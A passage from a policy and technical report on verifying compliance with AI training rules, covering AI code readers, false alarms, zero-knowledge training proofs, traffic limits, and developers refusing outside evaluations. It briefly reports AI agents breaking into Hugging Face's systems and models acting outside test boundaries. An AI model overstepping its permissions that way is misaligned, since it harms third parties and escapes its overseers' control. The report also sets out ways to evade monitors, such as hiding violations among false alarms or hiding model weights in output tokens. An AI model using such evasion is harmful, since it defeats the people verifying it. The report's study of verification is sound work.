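As a compromise, the two sides could agree on a pool of models to read the code, then choose one at random after the developer has committed to its code. The developer would have to deceive every model in the pool to be confident of success. Each side could instead bring its own reader, as with the computers in the sealed room, and a third party's reader could break ties. Without a tiebreaker, either the developer's reader could block every alarm or the verifier's could raise alarms at will.

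Both sides could test candidates on programs whose correct verdicts they knew, as Rowstron did with the wrong papers. If a candidate read 30,000 lawful programs without raising a false alarm, the rule of thumb for clean checks would give 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was below one in 10,000. At 20 minutes per program, the reading would take 10,000 hours, or about four days if 100 copies of the model shared it. Measuring how many violations a candidate misses is harder, because testers can include only the tricks they have thought of.

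### Human readers

A human inspector can ask what unfamiliar code is for and may recognise a forbidden idea in a new form. But an inspector who can judge the disputed lines can probably also remember the developer's secret algorithm.

The developer's employees already know the algorithm, so asking them to judge the code would reveal nothing new. Baker and colleagues would start with them if the automated checks were inconclusive, and admit the verifier's inspectors only as a last resort. But employees may be under pressure to protect the developer, especially if the developer is a state. The verifier could question several of them separately and look for disagreement.

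Restricted code would reduce how much any outsider has to see. At 200 lines an hour, reading the hypothetical developer's 100,000 lines would take 500 hours, but reading the 2,000 lines that run the model would take ten. Automated checks could reduce this to the lines they failed to classify, but those are likely to be the most original lines, which the developer most wants to hide.

### False alarms

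Suppose an automated reader examines a million workloads a day across a country's data centres. A workload is one job on the chips, such as a training experiment or a batch of requests to a finished model. The reader raises a false alarm on one lawful workload in 10,000 and catches 90% of violations. On average, there is one violation a day.

| | Workloads per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
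| Lawful | 999,999 | about 100 |
| In violation | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 101 |

Only 0.9 of about 101 alarms are real, so an investigator who follows up an alarm will find a lawful workload more than 99% of the time, even though the reader seems accurate. Each of those investigations may also expose some of the honest developer's code.

A cheating developer would not need to evade the reader if its violations looked like the false alarms that the verifier had grown used to dismissing. If the verifier can investigate only five alarms a day, the chance of exposing a single violation falls from 90% to about 4.5%. That is below the 10% needed to deter a developer that stands to lose ten times what it could gain.

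A developer that has to cheat repeatedly is more likely to be caught, assuming investigators recognise a violation when they see it. If the developer commits one violation a day for 100 days and the verifier investigates five randomly chosen alarms each day, there is a 99% chance that at least one violation will be investigated.

The number of alarms may also reveal cheating. Ten violations a day would add about 270 alarms over 30 days to the usual 3,000, while chance would normally move the total by only about 55. One violation a day would add 27, too few to distinguish from chance variation. A developer could hide more violations by finding ways to make its lawful work trigger fewer alarms.

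Having a second reader check every alarm would help if the two readers made unrelated mistakes. False alarms would fall to one every 100 days, and the pair would still catch 81% of violations. But strange code is likely to confuse both readers. If the second reader dismissed only nine out of ten false alarms, there would still be about ten a day, and 7.5% of the remaining alarms would be real.

Reading each program only once would be more effective. Many workloads use identical programs, which the verifier can recognise by their hashes. If the million daily workloads included only 1,000 new programs, the reader would raise one false alarm every ten days. Large training runs are rarer still, and a country with 200 a year could expect one false alarm in 50 years at the same error rate. Even if the reader wrongly flagged one lawful run in 100, it would raise two false alarms a year, few enough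 to investigate each one thoroughly. But each investigation could expose a developer's most valuable code, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to respond to an alarm.

Restricting the form of the code makes cheating harder to pass off as an honest mistake. An honest developer can run the frame and graph checks before training starts and fix whatever fails, so it would have little excuse if the submitted code failed them later. The verifier could treat such a failure as serious evidence, but an AI reader's alarm only as a reason to look more closely. In the invented case, if the graph stayed within the agreed limit, the verifier could clear the architecture without anyone reading the disputed lines. If the secret method pushed the graph over the limit, the developer would have to show the lines to somebody or find another way to prove its case.

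## Proofs and outside limits that leave the code unseen

The developer in the invented case could try to use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that its design is lawful while keeping the code on its own machines. The verifier could also limit what enters and leaves a data centre. This would not involve the code, but it would show only that no large training run took place there.

### A precedent from warhead inspection

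Arms inspectors may want to confirm that an object is a genuine nuclear warhead when its owner won't reveal the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical zero-knowledge protocol for this. A machine fires neutrons at the object, and detectors on the far side count those that pass through. The raw counts would reveal the design, so the owner gives each detector a secret starting count that would bring a genuine warhead's reading to an agreed total. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one detector and the total is 1,000, the owner starts that detector at 700.

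A genuine warhead makes every detector read about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about its shape. A fake makes some detectors read higher or lower. The owner could load one set of detectors so that a fake would pass, but the inspectors also have a warhead they know to be genuine, and they decide at random which set goes behind which object. The rigged set would be behind the genuine warhead half the time, so five rounds would expose the owner with 97% probability.

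This protocol needs a genuine warhead for comparison. A verifier has no reference copy of a lawful training run, so the developer has to prove a statement about a computation.

### Turning a computation into a proof

The developer commits to some hidden numbers and then proves that they satisfy a public set of equations. For a neural network, the hidden numbers are the weights and all the intermediate results, and the equations define how each result follows from earlier ones. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements for such a proof: an honest developer can always convince the verifier, a dishonest one has a negligible chance of doing so, and the verifier learns nothing except that the hidden numbers satisfy the equations.

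Random tests make some of this checking much cheaper than repeating the work. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, A and B, with n rows each takes about n³ multiplications. To test a claimed product C, the verifier can pick a random column of numbers r and check whether

A(Br) = Cr

This takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 16,384, a typical width in a very large model, that is about 5,500 times less work than recomputing the product. A wrong C will almost certainly fail the check.

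The shortcut, called Freivalds' algorithm, needs exact arithmetic. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that the algorithm would reject honest results from AI chips, because the two sides of the equation add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Earlier systems therefore convert the model's numbers to integers and prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed.

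The verifier also has to know which equations the developer is proving, and in many systems those equations reveal the architecture. Liang and colleagues' protocol, for example, hides the weights but makes the architecture public. This suits a company that sells access to a model of a well-known design, but not the hypothetical developer, whose secret is in the architecture and training method.

### What anyone has proved so far

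A proof of a training step has to cover the model's output, the gradient and the change to the weights. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took 882 seconds to prove one step for an image-recognition network with 10.1 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one step for a trillion-weight model would take about 2.8 years on the same hardware.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, is easier to prove when it changes few weights. A common method called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a system called VeriLoRA can prove one LoRA training step for a 13-billion-weight model in about 250 seconds on an A100, an older data-centre chip. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 29 days.

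*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step and a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes for the whole process. The figures deserve some caution because the paper also covers Wi-Fi sensing and keystroke eavesdropping, which have little to do with the proofs.

Liang and colleagues' method proves a finished model's test score, not how the developer obtained the weights. The developer commits to the weights before the verifier chooses the test passages, so the developer can't tune the model to them. This could help enforce a cap on test scores. Liang and colleagues calculated their proof times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on artificial data, not by timing a complete proof.

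| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Time to prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds | 1.6 MB |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds | – |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning | A language model | 17–31 seconds per step | 4–6 MB for all steps |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds (summed) | 17–20 MB |
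| Liang and colleagues | The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds (summed) | – |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | One full training step, by sampling | 405 billion | 7 hours on 1,024 chips (estimated) | 0.2 MB |

Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, a complete proof of the invented frontier run would take a million H100s about 1,600 years.

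### A proof that hides the architecture

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can close most of this gap by sampling, and their design also keeps the architecture private. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of one training step. The specification lists the model's operations and how the chips exchange data.
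2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step. Taps hash the traffic between servers, which gives the verifier evidence that the developer did not produce.
3. The verifier picks a step and some random entries in its results. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and feeds the results into a public checking program.
4. The program confirms that the results match the earlier hashes and that the sampled entries follow from the specification. It runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that can prove it ran a program correctly without revealing the program's private inputs. The verifier receives only the proof.

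The verifier doesn't need to trust the machine that repeats the step, because a false result should not yield a valid proof. The verifier also doesn't see the architecture, because the specification is a private input to the checking program. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the public record reveals only the number of layers and the approximate scale of the model.

The program checks 4,605 random entries in most of the large tables of results. The chance of missing every error is about 10⁻²⁰ if 1% of a table is wrong, but 63% if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong.

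Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one sampled step of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, would cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run this way would cost $1.4 billion, compared with their assumed training budget of $100 million. They suggest proving about ten full steps and making thousands of smaller checks, for about $326,000. Ten steps would be enough to catch a forbidden architecture, but probably not a rare violation.

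A cap on computation would take even less work to check. If a developer secretly trained on twice the declared data, about half its steps would use items missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those steps.

A developer could prove that a run followed a hidden specification even if that specification breaks the rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore let the checking program also test the specification against rules, such as a ban on a phase of reinforcement learning. In the invented case, the program could run the graph test for hidden reasoning, then prove that the specification passes and that the same specification produced the model, without showing the disputed lines to anyone outside the company.

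This would settle the dispute if the checking program supported the secret method. The program supports a fixed set of operations, and a developer that asked for a new one would give away a clue about its method. A lawful design that exceeds the graph limit would also fail here, as it would in a sealed facility.

The design is still a long way from working. The paper gives an estimate of about 36 months for a deployable proof of concept and lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has proved the gradient calculation in the chips' own arithmetic, even for a language model with a million weights. If that turns out to be impossible, the protocol will have to be redesigned. Making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests of a seven-billion-weight model on eight H100s, but most figures for the overhead of proving are estimates.

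The seven-hour estimate also assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. Large runs use millions of tokens per step, and every weight's gradient depends on all of them. Proving a whole step could therefore take much longer unless the verifier also sampled parts of the batch. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models.

Honest runs could fail too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a run of this size. With 1,000 errors in different steps, ten full-step checks would have about a 10% chance of hitting one, and the developer would then have to explain why its rerun didn't match. Mistakes in the proof software could also let a dishonest run pass. Researchers have found errors in other proof systems that let a dishonest prover prove false statements.

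For these reasons, Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup plan and would use a sealed room until the proofs mature. The two approaches can use the same commitments, so the verifier could later demand proofs about old records.

### Sampling at a million-fold overhead

A participant in a 2026 forum discussion found that, in tests on tiny models, proving a single output token from a finished model took over a million times as long as producing it. The participant argued that such proofs could still be practical if the verifier picked tokens at random after the model had produced them. A site that set aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs could prove 10⁻³ / 10⁶ = 10⁻⁹ of its output, or one token in a billion.

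Cryptographers objected to this figure because each new token depends on the text before it, so the proof has to cover that text too. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, the proof takes about 10,000 times as much computation, and the same budget is enough to prove only one token in 10¹³. Future methods may avoid much of this extra work.

If the verifier checks each token with probability p, the chance of missing all m false tokens is about e^(−pm). The chance of detection reaches 10%, which was enough for deterrence in the earlier examples, when m is about 0.105/p, and 95% when m is about 3/p.

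| Share of tokens proved | False tokens at 10% detection | False tokens at 95% detection | Time to generate the latter at a very large site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁹ | 105 million | 3 billion | 7.5 seconds |
| 1 in 10¹³ | 1.05 trillion | 30 trillion | 21 hours |

The last column uses the earlier worst case of 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. A developer who smuggled out a one-terabyte model by hiding two bytes in each false token would need 500 billion false tokens. The verifier would almost certainly detect this at the first rate, but would have only a 5% chance of detecting it at the second.

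Converting the model to integers made the proofs about ten times faster in the same experiments, but the integer version did not always match the real model. As with a replay that tolerates small differences, the developer could use the mismatches to hide information, at about 0.3 bits per token. If all the output of the very large site left the building, a one-terabyte model could leave hidden in it in about 19 hours.

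### Why training is harder to sample

These figures are for running a finished model, where the verifier can check one token and ignore the rest. Training processes whole passages at once, so the penalty for long contexts should largely disappear. But a training step involves vastly more computation than generating one token.

Suppose the invented run of 10²⁶ operations had 100,000 equal steps of 10²¹ operations each. At a million-fold overhead, setting aside 0.1% of the run's computing power would be enough to prove 10¹⁷ operations, or a ten-thousandth of one step. The verifier would therefore have to sample inside steps, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose.

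A false step can also do far more damage than a false token. A developer could replace all the weights in one step with weights from a forbidden run, and a verifier that fully checked ten steps out of 100,000 would have only a 0.01% chance of checking that one. The verifier would also need to test every step in a way that takes little compute, such as measuring how far the weights moved. Each step builds on the last, so each proof has to show that its starting weights are the ones the previous step produced.

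### Checking the size of the work instead

A verifier can learn something from a rerun on the developer's own machines without a zero-knowledge proof and without knowing what program they run. It can compare hashes of the data entering and leaving the machines with hashes from the original work. It can also limit the size of that data and the computation available for the rerun.

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, base a test on these outside measurements. They call a workload compartmentalized if its traffic splits into input-output pairs that stay within limits on the size of each input, the size of each output, and the computation needed to get from the input to the output. The developer commits to its model and code beforehand, and each rerun starts from those fixed files.

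Ordinary use of a finished model fits within tight limits. A million-token request takes up about two megabytes, and the answer depends only on that request and the fixed files. Training on a trillion tokens requires a million times as much input.

A developer could not get around the limit by dividing the training into pieces of a million tokens each, because every piece has to start from the weights that the previous piece produced, and those are not in the fixed files. The weights and optimiser state of a very large model take up 10 to 20 terabytes, which is five to ten million times the size of the request. Even if the developer compressed each update to one bit per weight, an update to a trillion-weight model would take up 125 gigabytes, more than 60,000 times the limit.

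The computation doesn't fit either. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so a million-token request to a trillion-weight model takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The hypothetical training run is 50 million times larger. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their test while carrying out a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to evade the test. This is a strong claim because it covers algorithms nobody has invented yet, and it depends on the verifier being able to enforce all three limits on machines it doesn't trust.

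Other designs limit traffic without rerunning anything. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data centre into small groups of chips and capping each group's outside traffic at a level high enough for serving users but too low for frontier training. A router would send each request to a random group, which would make it harder for the groups to cooperate on training.

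Caps like these may slow training without stopping it. At ten megabytes a second, a set of servers would need 28 hours to send one update for a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. But the training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, compressed its updates 146-fold and sent them only once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion weights and each step took ten seconds, the servers would compute for five minutes and then send data for about 46, so training would take about ten times as long. Covenant-72B used only 20 groups of machines, however, and a frontier run would have to coordinate thousands.

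Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict because much of the work consists of running the model and scoring its attempts. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that uses the monitored 95% of its computing power to generate attempts, which the limits allow, and the remaining 5% to train on them in secret. The developer would still have to bring the improved weights back to the monitored site, so the verifier would need to approve every new set of files and watch for small updates hidden in ordinary traffic, such as video sent to the model.

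All these limits distinguish a large training run from ordinary use, so they can enforce a ban on training frontier models at a site. They cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. A site with permission to train needs to store terabytes of changing weights and use months of compute, and limits that allow this also allow an unlawful run of the same size. In the invented case, they would not settle the dispute over hidden reasoning.

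Outside limits can still reduce the number of places where anyone has to examine code. If a developer owned 20 data centres and trained in two of them, the verifier could restrict the other 18 to running approved models without examining their code. It would have to check the developer's secret method only at the two training sites, using a sealed rerun or a working proof.

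## When the developer refuses an evaluation

Reruns, code checks and proofs all need the developer to supply files or run programs, and a developer can refuse. The best evidence on how developers refuse comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as hacking. AI companies already let some outsiders run these tests, and in 2026 they argued publicly with each other about how much the outsiders should see. An honest developer may have good reasons to refuse an evaluation, but a developer that broke the rules can give the same reasons.

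### Grounds for refusal

A developer often has no legal duty to agree to an evaluation. It may also want to hide the result, because a rival could learn from the score how capable the model is and, if it also knows the amount of computation used, how efficient the developer's methods are.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. The invented developer has the same problem because its secret method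 and the disputed design are in the same lines of code.

The tests themselves can go wrong. Some evaluations of hacking ability lower a model's safeguards to measure what it could do without them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models acted outside a test's intended boundaries.

Thorough tests also need deep access. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, among other things (METR, 2026). A rival could use the raw chain of thought as training data for its own model. METR would like more access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that outsiders testing unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and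 infrastructure as an employee doing similar work, including the training code. An evaluator with that access could read an algorithmic secret directly.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal power to overcome a refusal. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets it request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that withholds access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

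For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The invented developer's secret method would save a rival about 2.3 million chip-days on each model, or roughly $110 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The maximum fine would exceed the damage from a leak unless several rivals copied the method. A smaller company with an equally valuable secret would face a lower maximum fine, and might prefer to pay it rather than risk a leak.

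The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, but it does not require a sealed facility or any other technical safeguard. It also largely excludes models that a company uses only internally. It exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would do little to stop a state from hiding a military training run.

American law is much weaker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use outside assessors, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can comply by reporting that it used none. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported in the autumn that no law required outside evaluations, and that the EU Act recommends hiring third-party evaluators but doesn't require it. The claim that no law required outside evaluations is too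 broad if it includes audits, because Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. But an audit can be limited to whether a company followed its own safety procedures, with no testing of its models.

The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. A developer may find it hard to refuse. WPXI's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that, at the administration's request, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of process as a long-term default.

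On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

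After talks with the White House on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A signatory that turned its auditor away would break a public promise, but not a law. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's own controls work, which is different from checking whether a training run obeyed an outside rule.

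### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September 2026 and promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also committed to giving them "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

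Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report. NPR noted a possible conflict of interest because Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies.

OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is most of what an inspector would want for checking a training rule.

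The individual agreements were narrower. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, got six weeks of access to a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not comparable to an employee's access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to, and can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. METR's study of misaligned behaviour covers one large reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed something broader.

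*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four evaluators has access to Slack, where employees discuss their work, and none is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The second gap matters more for verifying training rules, because checking compliance is the job a treaty inspector would do.

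### Refusals and restrictions in 2026

Outright refusals are rare in the public record. One occurred in September 2026, when Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute's director wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico later reported that the White House had asked for further models to be kept from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had confirmed this. If the report is right, the refusals were due to the evaluator's nationality and are not evidence about the models.

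More often, a developer agrees to an evaluation but restricts it. OpenAI agreed that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. A standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

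A developer and an evaluator may disagree about what an evaluation covers. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and was treating the evaluation as covering only part of a model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the position. He said that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, including transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell where the limits on access are. Nightingale, another AI safety non-profit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

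Restrictions on publication can also hide what a developer refused to show. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A contract that Reuters saw barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Evaluators may even hold back in their reports without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate. The researchers had planned a two-day visit but needed six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The researchers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received, but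 said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

The new agreements partly address this problem. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can explain how redactions limited its findings, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms let the public see a refusal, but the reason remains hard to check. If OpenAI withholds a file to protect intellectual property, Apollo may be unable to tell whether the file also contains unfavourable evidence.

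### How repeated tests reveal a score

A developer that wants to keep its scores secret could offer only a "pass" or "fail". An enclave like the one in the Gemini pilot could run the test and release only that result. One result at an agreed cap reveals little about the score, but the verifier can recover the score by asking for results at other caps.

Suppose a model scores 73 on a scale from 0 to 100. The verifier first asks whether the score is above 50, then uses each answer to place the next threshold in the middle of the remaining range.

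| Test | Is the score above … | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 50–100 |
| 2 | 75 | No | 50–75 |
| 3 | 62.5 | Yes | 62.5–75 |
| 4 | 68.75 | Yes | 68.75–75 |
| 5 | 71.88 | Yes | 71.88–75 |
| 6 | 73.44 | No | 71.88–73.44 |
| 7 | 72.66 | Yes | 72.66–73.44 |

Each answer halves the range of possible scores, so n answers leave a range 100 / 2ⁿ points wide. After seven answers, the range is only 0.78 points wide, which reveals almost as much as publishing the score would.

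Fixing the thresholds beforehand prevents the verifier from choosing each new one to narrow the remaining range. Seven thresholds spread evenly from 12.5 to 87.5 would still place the model's score within a band 12.5 points wide, so the number of thresholds needs a limit too. A treaty with caps on five tests could combine the results into one answer, which would be "pass" only if the model stayed under every cap. The verifier would not learn which test came closest to failing.

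Noise in the test gives the developer some protection. If the model answers 73% of 400 questions correctly, its score on a fresh set could differ by about four points in either direction by chance. But the verifier can find the score on the original set to within a point, and averaging over several sets would reduce the noise.

Repeated tests can also help a dishonest developer. If a model over the cap has a 10% chance of passing by luck, submitting it ten times, with fresh questions each time, gives a 65% chance of at least one pass. The developer could also submit slightly different versions and learn from the results which changes help it pass the hidden test. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance which models the verifier will test, how many attempts each model gets, what the thresholds are and what happens after a failure. If they agreed on seven tests, the developer's refusal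 of an eighth is not grounds for suspicion.

### What a refusal proves

Shavit would count a developer's refusal to take a test it had agreed to against the developer. He compares this to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is itself an indication of guilt. This follows fairly directly from his assumption that the developer is a covert adversary, because a developer that refuses openly no longer looks compliant.

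Baker and colleagues mention two ways to treat a refusal. The verifier could presume that the developer broke the underlying rule, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Alternatively, the agreement could make non-cooperation a procedural violation, so the verifier would not have to decide what the developer was hiding. The EU AI Act already works this second way, since the Commission can fine a provider for withholding access without first showing that its model breaks any other rule.

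Whether the presumption of guilt is fair depends on how many honest developers would also refuse. The standard economic approach to this question comes from separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. They analysed a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it for free, and who may stay silent but can't present false evidence. They found that buyers should assume a silent seller's product is of the worst quality.

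The same argument applies to a developer and a verifier. Suppose each developer has a compliance quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and wants the verifier to believe that its quality is high. If every developer stayed silent, the verifier would assume the average, 0.5, so any developer above 0.5 would gain by showing its evidence. Once they do, the silent developers average 0.25, and any of them above 0.25 would gain by showing theirs. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain, so the verifier is right to assume the worst about any developer that refuses.

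### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that this reasoning fails if disclosure harms the developer, for example because competitors can use the information. The harm, c, is measured on the same scale as the verifier's trust. If c is 0.1, the developer would give up a tenth of the distance between no trust and full trust to avoid the disclosure.

A developer of quality q ends up with q − c if it discloses. If all developers below some threshold t stay silent, the verifier assumes that a silent developer has quality t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold gains equally from either choice:

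t − c = t/2

t = 2c

Developers below 2c therefore refuse the evaluation. Suppose that those below 0.05 have broken the rules, which makes one developer in 20 a violator. If 2c is at least 0.05, every violator refuses, and violators make up 0.05 / (2c) of all refusers.

| Cost of disclosure, c | Share of developers that refuse | Violators among refusers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 50% |
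| 0.1 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 5% |

At a disclosure cost of 0.1, 20 out of 100 developers refuse, and five of them are violators. At 0.3, 60 refuse, including the same five violators. A verifier that presumed guilt would be wrong about three refusers in four at the lower cost and about eleven in twelve at the higher one. At 0.5 nobody discloses, so a refusal gives the verifier no new information.

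Confidential methods lower c, which makes a refusal stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose full trust is worth $1 billion to the invented developer in licences and contracts. If an inspector reads its code openly, there is a 50% chance of a leak that lets three rivals each train one model with the secret method. If the developer loses the $110 million that each rival saves, its expected loss is $165 million and c is 0.165. Among developers in this position, about 15% of refusers would be violators. If a sealed facility cut the chance of a leak to 5%, c would fall to about 0.017, and every refuser would be a violator. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a verifier that wants to draw conclusions from refusals should first pay for good confidentiality.

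A penalty for refusal has a similar effect on who refuses. If a developer that refuses incurs a penalty f on top of the lost trust, the threshold becomes 2(c − f). With c at 0.3 and f at 0.2, only developers below 0.2 refuse, as they would if c were 0.1 and there were no penalty. But a penalty pushes honest developers to accept the full cost of disclosure, whereas a sealed facility spares them most of it. Honest developers with the most valuable secrets may still refuse, and then they also incur the penalty.

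### How far the model applies

The calculation assumes that every developer faces the same cost and that the verifier knows it. In practice, a developer with an ordinary method can claim that it is extremely valuable. Suppose half of the developers have a cost of 0.1 and half a cost of 0.3, and the verifier doesn't know which are which. The average quality of those who refuse is then about 0.22. Each developer refuses if its quality is below that average plus its own cost, so the cut-off is 0.32 for the low-cost group and 0.52 for the high-cost group. Because the high-cost developers raise the average, more low-cost developers refuse than would if the verifier knew their cost, and violators make up only about 15% of the refusers in the low-cost group instead of 25%.

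How much a developer stands to lose from an evaluation may also be related to whether it followed the rules. If the developers with the best methods are also the most careful, many of those who refuse will be honest. But if a forbidden design is what makes a method valuable, a refusal will be stronger evidence of a violation than it appears from the table.

Another assumption is that disclosure reveals the developer's exact quality, whereas a pass-or-fail test shows only that it is above 0.05. If all honest developers take the test, those who pass average 0.525 and those who refuse average 0.025. Passing then raises the verifier's estimate of a developer's quality by 0.5, so honest developers will accept any cost below that. If nobody takes the test, the verifier assumes that a silent developer has quality 0.5, and passing would raise this by only 0.025. At a cost of 0.1, both patterns are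 stable, so the outcome depends on which one an industry starts with. An agreement that required the test of everyone from the first day could make refusal strong evidence of low quality, but in an industry where refusing is normal, every developer might refuse the same test.

The model also assumes that the developer has the evidence and cannot fake it. A company that deleted its checkpoints before any rule required it to keep them cannot disclose them, even if its training was lawful. The model also leaves out punishment for a proven violation. Without punishment, if disclosure itself had almost no downside, some violators would disclose their violations to avoid being presumed to have done something worse. If the punishment were heavy, all violators would refuse, and the verifier could be even more confident about what a refusal meant.

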